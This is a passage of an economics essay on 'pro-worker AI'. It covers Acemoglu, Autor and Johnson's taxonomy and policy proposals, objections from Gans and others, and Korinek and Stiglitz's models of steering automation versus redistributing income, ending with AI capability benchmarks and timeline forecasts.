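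Their last explanation is that AI researchers want to replace human work. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 1960, by contrast, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a close partnership between people and computers. But mission statements are weak evidence of where research money goes, and *The Wrong Kind of AI?* cites a 2018 survey in which many AI start-ups described their products as enhancing human capabilities. A lab might also pursue general AI only because it expects the largest profits there, in which case ideology would explain little.

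### Which technologies help workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types and use an electrician's work to illustrate four of them.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
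| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics and occupancy sensors need expert installation | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-leveling | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |

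Only technology that creates new tasks counts as clearly pro-worker. A better tool can help or hurt workers because it can lower the price of what they produce. If electricians can wire twice as many rooms in an hour but the price per room falls by more than half, they earn less per hour.

Real products are harder to classify. Schneider Electric has built an AI assistant that helps technicians diagnose faults and drafts maintenance reports, reportedly halving the time engineers spend on them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call it pro-worker because they expect it to let people take on harder problems. But it could also let less experienced technicians compete with experienced ones, and there are no data on its effect on wages.

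### Policies and the distortions they address

The 2026 paper proposes nine policies, some of which match the distortions better than others. Taxing hiring, training, equipment and software equally would directly address the tax gap. The Tax Policy Center, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, similarly favors taxing capital income more firmly over creating a new tax on AI alone. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing power a sensible way to slow automation, but this tax would also raise the cost of Schneider's assistant.

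The authors propose antitrust enforcement, research grants and prize competitions to counter path dependence. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, and they would direct some of that money toward AI that works well with people. They also want government to use its buying power in health care and education. Public insurance pays for 43 percent of American health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Experts inside government would help agencies decide what to ask for.

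Giving workers a voice in how firms use AI may discourage intrusive monitoring and automation that only shifts income to shareholders. But it could also raise wages further above workers' outside options, which would strengthen firms' incentive to automate. Stronger legal rights over the work used to train AI would protect the value of expertise. Looser occupational licensing would let nurses, for instance, use AI to do more of what doctors do, which expands opportunity but doesn't correct a bias toward automation. The authors offer no specific remedy for the ambition to replace human work.

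### Is there a bias to correct?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI development is pro-worker. They judge that most of it isn't, based on anecdotes and an informal reading of the industry. The Brookings version says that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI, but the abstract of the working paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), says only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

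Usage data don't settle the matter. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use of its Claude models through its programming interface followed an automation pattern, in which people hand over a task, compared with about half of conversations in its app. These figures show what customers do with a general-purpose model, but not which uses the developers were aiming at or whether a delegated task replaced a worker or freed one for something new.

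The economist Joshua Gans objects to the definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads it also lowers its price. Nobody calls schooling bad for workers, but Gans argues that universal education would also have mixed effects under this definition, since literate people earned more when few others could read.

The best reply is that a skill's value depends on demand as well as scarcity. Fiber optics let more people install networks and also created the demand for their work, so a technology can spread a skill and raise its value at the same time. The authors also call expertise-leveling tools ambiguous, not harmful, and acknowledge that they open opportunities for lower-paid workers. Even so, Gans has shown that "pro-worker" is a poor name for a test that education might fail, because a tool can be good for most workers while reducing the pay of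 those who already have the skill.

Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb had earlier made the related argument that automating one person's expertise can open up work for many others. In ride-hailing, for example, navigation software and the apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and many more people became drivers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept this account but add that average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. Whether the change was good for workers depends on how one weighs the gains to newcomers, who evidently preferred driving to their alternatives, against the losses to the drivers they undercut. Driverless cars may now eliminate the jobs of both groups.

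Gans also objects that economists should identify what the market misprices before promoting particular technologies. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that officials lack the knowledge to choose which technologies will succeed. Acemoglu and Restrepo have an answer for taxes and rents, because both can make a machine profitable when it costs society more than the worker it replaces. Equalizing taxes would not require anyone to predict which inventions will help workers.

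Grants and government purchasing would require such predictions, and the authors' examples show how hard these are to make. One of their pro-worker tools is an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. They suspect that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use it to guide cleaners or to monitor and dismiss them.

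## Korinek and Stiglitz on when steering beats redistribution

Acemoglu and Restrepo's case requires the market to get the direction of technology wrong. In *Steering Technological Progress*, first circulated as a draft in 2020, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) start from a market that produces as much as possible and ask whether a government should change the direction anyway. They added results on safety nets and on the limits of steering in later work (Korinek and Stiglitz 2025, 2026).

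If a planner can redistribute income at no cost, it can choose the technology that yields the most output, then divide that output as it likes. If F(ℓ; A) is the output from factors ℓ with technology A, the planner chooses A so that F_A = 0, meaning that no small change in technology would raise output. Competitive firms already choose this technology, so in this benchmark the planner has no reason to change it and addresses inequality only through transfers.

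If the planner can't transfer income at all, people live on what their labor and capital earn, and the planner can affect those earnings only by choosing the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz place real governments somewhere between these two cases. When output is near its maximum, a small change in technology hardly affects it but may noticeably change wages, so some steering is worthwhile whenever it shifts income toward people who need it more.

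### A tax on a technology

The planner can get firms to choose its preferred technology by taxing or subsidizing each kind. If everyone counts equally, the tax on technology A is

τ = −Σ (∂y_i/∂A) × (u′_i − ū′)/ū′

The sum runs over people. For person i, ∂y_i/∂A is how much their income changes with slightly more of the technology, and u′_i is how much an extra dollar is worth to them. The average of u′_i across people is ū′. The change in a person's income is the change in each factor's pay times the amount of that factor they own, added up across factors.

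The planner therefore tends to subsidize a technology that raises the pay of cleaners, who need an extra dollar more than most, and taxes one that shifts income from cleaners to landlords. If an extra dollar were worth the same to everyone, the planner would neither tax nor subsidize technology.

### Automating a third of tasks instead of half

Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to automation with a simple task model. Machines do a fraction A of all tasks and people do the rest, so output is

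Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1−A)

Capitalists earn the fraction A of output and workers earn 1 − A. Output is highest when A equals capital's share of the economy's total endowment of capital and labor. If that share is half, the market automates half of the tasks and the two groups earn the same total income.

Suppose that the planner gives workers a weight of 0.8 and capitalists a weight of 0.2, which fits a society where four people in five are workers and everyone counts equally. Utility is the logarithm of income, so a 1 percent raise is worth the same to rich and poor. The planner's best choice then satisfies

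0.2/A − 0.8/(1 − A) + ln((1 − A)/A) = 0

which gives A of about 0.345. Compared with the market outcome, output falls 4.8 percent, workers' income rises 24.8 percent and capitalists' income falls 34.3 percent. These numbers are a calculation from the model, not an estimate for any real economy. The paper itself proves the general result that the planner's choice lies between the capitalists' weight, here 20 percent, and the market's 50 percent.

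The cost of steering rises steeply as automation falls. Cutting automation from 50 to 49 percent raises workers' income by 2 percent and costs only 0.02 percent of output. At 34.5 percent, capitalists lose $2.11 for each further dollar workers gain. The planner stops there because an extra dollar is worth 2.11 times as much to a worker as to a capitalist. A tax of about 0.6 percent of the original output on each percentage point of automation would lead firms to choose the same level.

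Inventing new tasks for people also lowers the automated fraction, so the planner doesn't have to ban machines. But the model keeps the amounts of capital and labor fixed, so it probably understates the losses from steering. Capitalists who lose a third of their income may save less or invest abroad, which would also reduce wages.

### Helping workers by improving machines

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a planner who chooses between augmenting labor and augmenting capital. If labor and capital are gross complements, a planner who gives more weight to workers augments capital more, because improving one factor makes the other relatively scarce, as with the haulage firm's drivers and trucks.

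In a hypothetical economy with σ = 0.5, each unit of labor and each unit of capital counts for two, and workers earn half of output. If researchers had instead made capital count for three and labor for 1.5, output would be the same, but workers would earn two thirds of it. Their pay would be a third higher even though each unit of their labor would count for less.

This result is in tension with Korinek and Stiglitz's favorite example of labor-friendly technology, the intelligent assistant. They class assistants as labor-augmenting, including headsets that guide factory workers through complicated jobs and navigation systems for drivers. They acknowledge that such tools can lower pay and think this may have happened to ride-sharing drivers.

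As with the electricians' tools, pay also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Korinek's memo *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* lists this among the things to check, along with the size of the market and labor's share of the product's value. The planner can also help poor people as consumers by directing innovation toward the goods they spend the most on.

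Slides by Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) give a further example, in which scientists can either make the whole economy more efficient or improve automation. In this model, general efficiency gains always raise unskilled wages, but more automation research lowers them if machines are good enough substitutes for unskilled workers. In that case, a government that funds research could raise unskilled wages by moving scientists from automation to general efficiency, without taxing machines.

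### Bargaining power and the value of work

Firms may also choose technology to keep workers easy to replace. In the 2021 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz, a more specialized production process gets more output from the same labor but also gives workers more bargaining power, because fewer people can do each job. The firm stops specializing when the extra output no longer covers the rise in wages. A planner who cares enough about workers would specialize further. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that firms may have adopted the conveyor belt and the standardized procedures of fast-food kitchens partly to weaken workers' bargaining position.

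This part of the argument is closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because the firm gives up production to avoid paying higher wages. That loss would matter even if income were easy to redistribute. However, all workers in the model are alike, so specialization excludes nobody. In practice, making a job harder to fill protects the people who have it at the expense of those who want it.

Work also gives people an identity, social contact and a sense of purpose. Korinek's memo cites research in which people who lost their jobs had worse physical and mental health, and their children did worse in education. Korinek and Stiglitz add these effects to the planner's calculation as a separate benefit or cost of each technology. Firms in the model ignore them because Korinek and Stiglitz assume that people supply the same labor whatever the job is like. Real employers often have to pay more for unpleasant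 work, so they have some reason to make it better.

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, but a dull or humiliating job is still unpleasant. The planner should therefore care more about the quality of work as incomes rise. The same is true if a universal basic income already covers people's material needs.

### Whether transfers are cheaper

One objection to steering is that a government should let firms produce as much as possible and then tax the winners. This would be the better policy if no money were lost in the transfer. In the automation example, workers would get the same 24.8 percent raise, and capitalists would lose 24.8 percent of their income instead of the 34.3 percent they lose under steering.

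In practice, transfers lose some value because taxes discourage work and saving and governments have to run the programs. The table extends the example to a planner who can use both steering and redistribution. Output is measured before transfer losses, and all changes are relative to the market without policy.

| Loss on each dollar transferred | Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capitalists' income |
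|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No change | +60% | −60% |
| 25 cents | 43% | −1.0% | +41% | −53% |
| Transfers impossible | 34.5% | −4.8% | +25% | −34% |

When transfers lose 25 cents on the dollar, the planner does most of its redistribution through them but still steers a little, because a small amount of steering costs less than the transfers it replaces. The planner relies on steering alone only when transfers lose more than about 53 cents on the dollar. This agrees with the general result in Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) that steering is worth more when safety nets are less efficient. So the objection is right that most of the money should come from transfers, but it doesn't show that the best amount of steering is zero.

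In other models too, the case for intervening depends on what the tax system can do. In *Inefficient Automation* (2022), displaced workers cannot borrow enough to get through the move to new jobs. Generous enough taxes and transfers would fix this without a tax on automation, but governments probably lack them, according to the paper, so it studies taxing automation as a second-best policy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of redistribution. In its model, a tax on workers whom AI complements can compensate the workers whom AI replaces and leave both groups at least as well off as before. The necessary tax rates change as AI improves, so the government would have to keep adjusting them.

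Politics may be a larger obstacle than efficiency. Korinek's memo cites an estimate that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. Steering doesn't require spending on that scale, which may make it easier to pass. But capitalists in the example lose more from steering than from an efficient transfer that helps workers just as much, so they have more reason to fight it. Steering also needs a capable government, and Stiglitz told Fortune that technology leaders are "pushing for smaller government" while promoting AI (Gioino 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). If they succeed, the government will be less able to either steer or redistribute.

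The model also assumes that the planner knows how each technology affects everyone's pay. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone can predict this, which weakens the case for steering because it has a low economic cost only if it goes in the right direction. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that the problem gets worse the more fundamental an innovation is. They suggest that inventors may be better judges than officials. Governments could also commit in advance to taxes or subsidies that take effect once an invention's impact is clear. This would give inventors a reason to consider workers early on, if they believed that a later government would keep the commitment.

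### When labor loses its value

In later versions of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology lowers the value of labor, but past a critical threshold its benefit declines and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. This is plausible because, although workers who earn less need help more, a technology that raises wages by 10 percent is worth $4,000 a year to someone earning $40,000 and only $400 to someone earning $4,000. Any remaining steering should aim increasingly at human well-being instead of productivity at work.

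In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model when taxing AI becomes worthwhile. They find that this happens once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones, which may occur when AI can replace them across enough tasks. Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold is instead the point at which steering begins to lose its value. If both are roughly right, discouraging the use of AI may help workers much only for a limited period.

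In an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek concludes that steering AI now would allow time to build other ways of sharing income. One proposal is a "Seed Universal Income", which would grow automatically as non-labor income grows. Others are dividends and public stakes in AI companies. If machines can eventually do almost everything for less than people need to live on, Korinek thinks it would be best to phase out work gradually.

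### How much time steering has

Because of the threshold, the value of steering depends on how fast AI can replace workers. Acemoglu and colleagues plan for an economy in which human expertise keeps its value. They consider the main tasks of teachers, health workers and craftspeople unsuited to full automation "at least at present". They argue that an automation tool has to be almost flawless, while an assistant can be useful even if it often makes mistakes, because an expert can catch them.

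The Remote Labor Index tests part of this claim by measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent.

Agents still fall short on most of the projects, so the claim about reliability holds for now. But a client who can check the work cheaply can benefit from an agent that sometimes fails, as long as its successes are worth more than the cost of checking its work and redoing its failures. That was rarely true when agents succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, but it could often be true at 41.3 percent. The index covers only remote work, so it is weak evidence about nurses or electricians.

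Forecasts for advanced AI differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

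Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Hospitals, for example, would still have to change their procedures, and regulators their rules. Wages could therefore hold up for years after AI can do the work, which would affect the threshold because it depends on what labor earns.

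Policies that redirect invention work slowly. A research grant may take five years to produce something that a hospital or a builder can buy. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, many such products would arrive after AI had overtaken the experts they were meant to assist, whereas on Erdil's median date they would be useful for most of a decade. Equalizing taxes on labor and machines works sooner, because it affects what firms buy as well as what inventors develop.

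Uncertainty about how fast AI will develop is a reason to start on redistribution now, even for people who expect slow progress. If AI develops slowly, an income that grows with non-labor earnings will stay small and cost little. If AI develops quickly and a government has relied on steering alone, workers could lose most of their earnings before the government has built anything to replace them.
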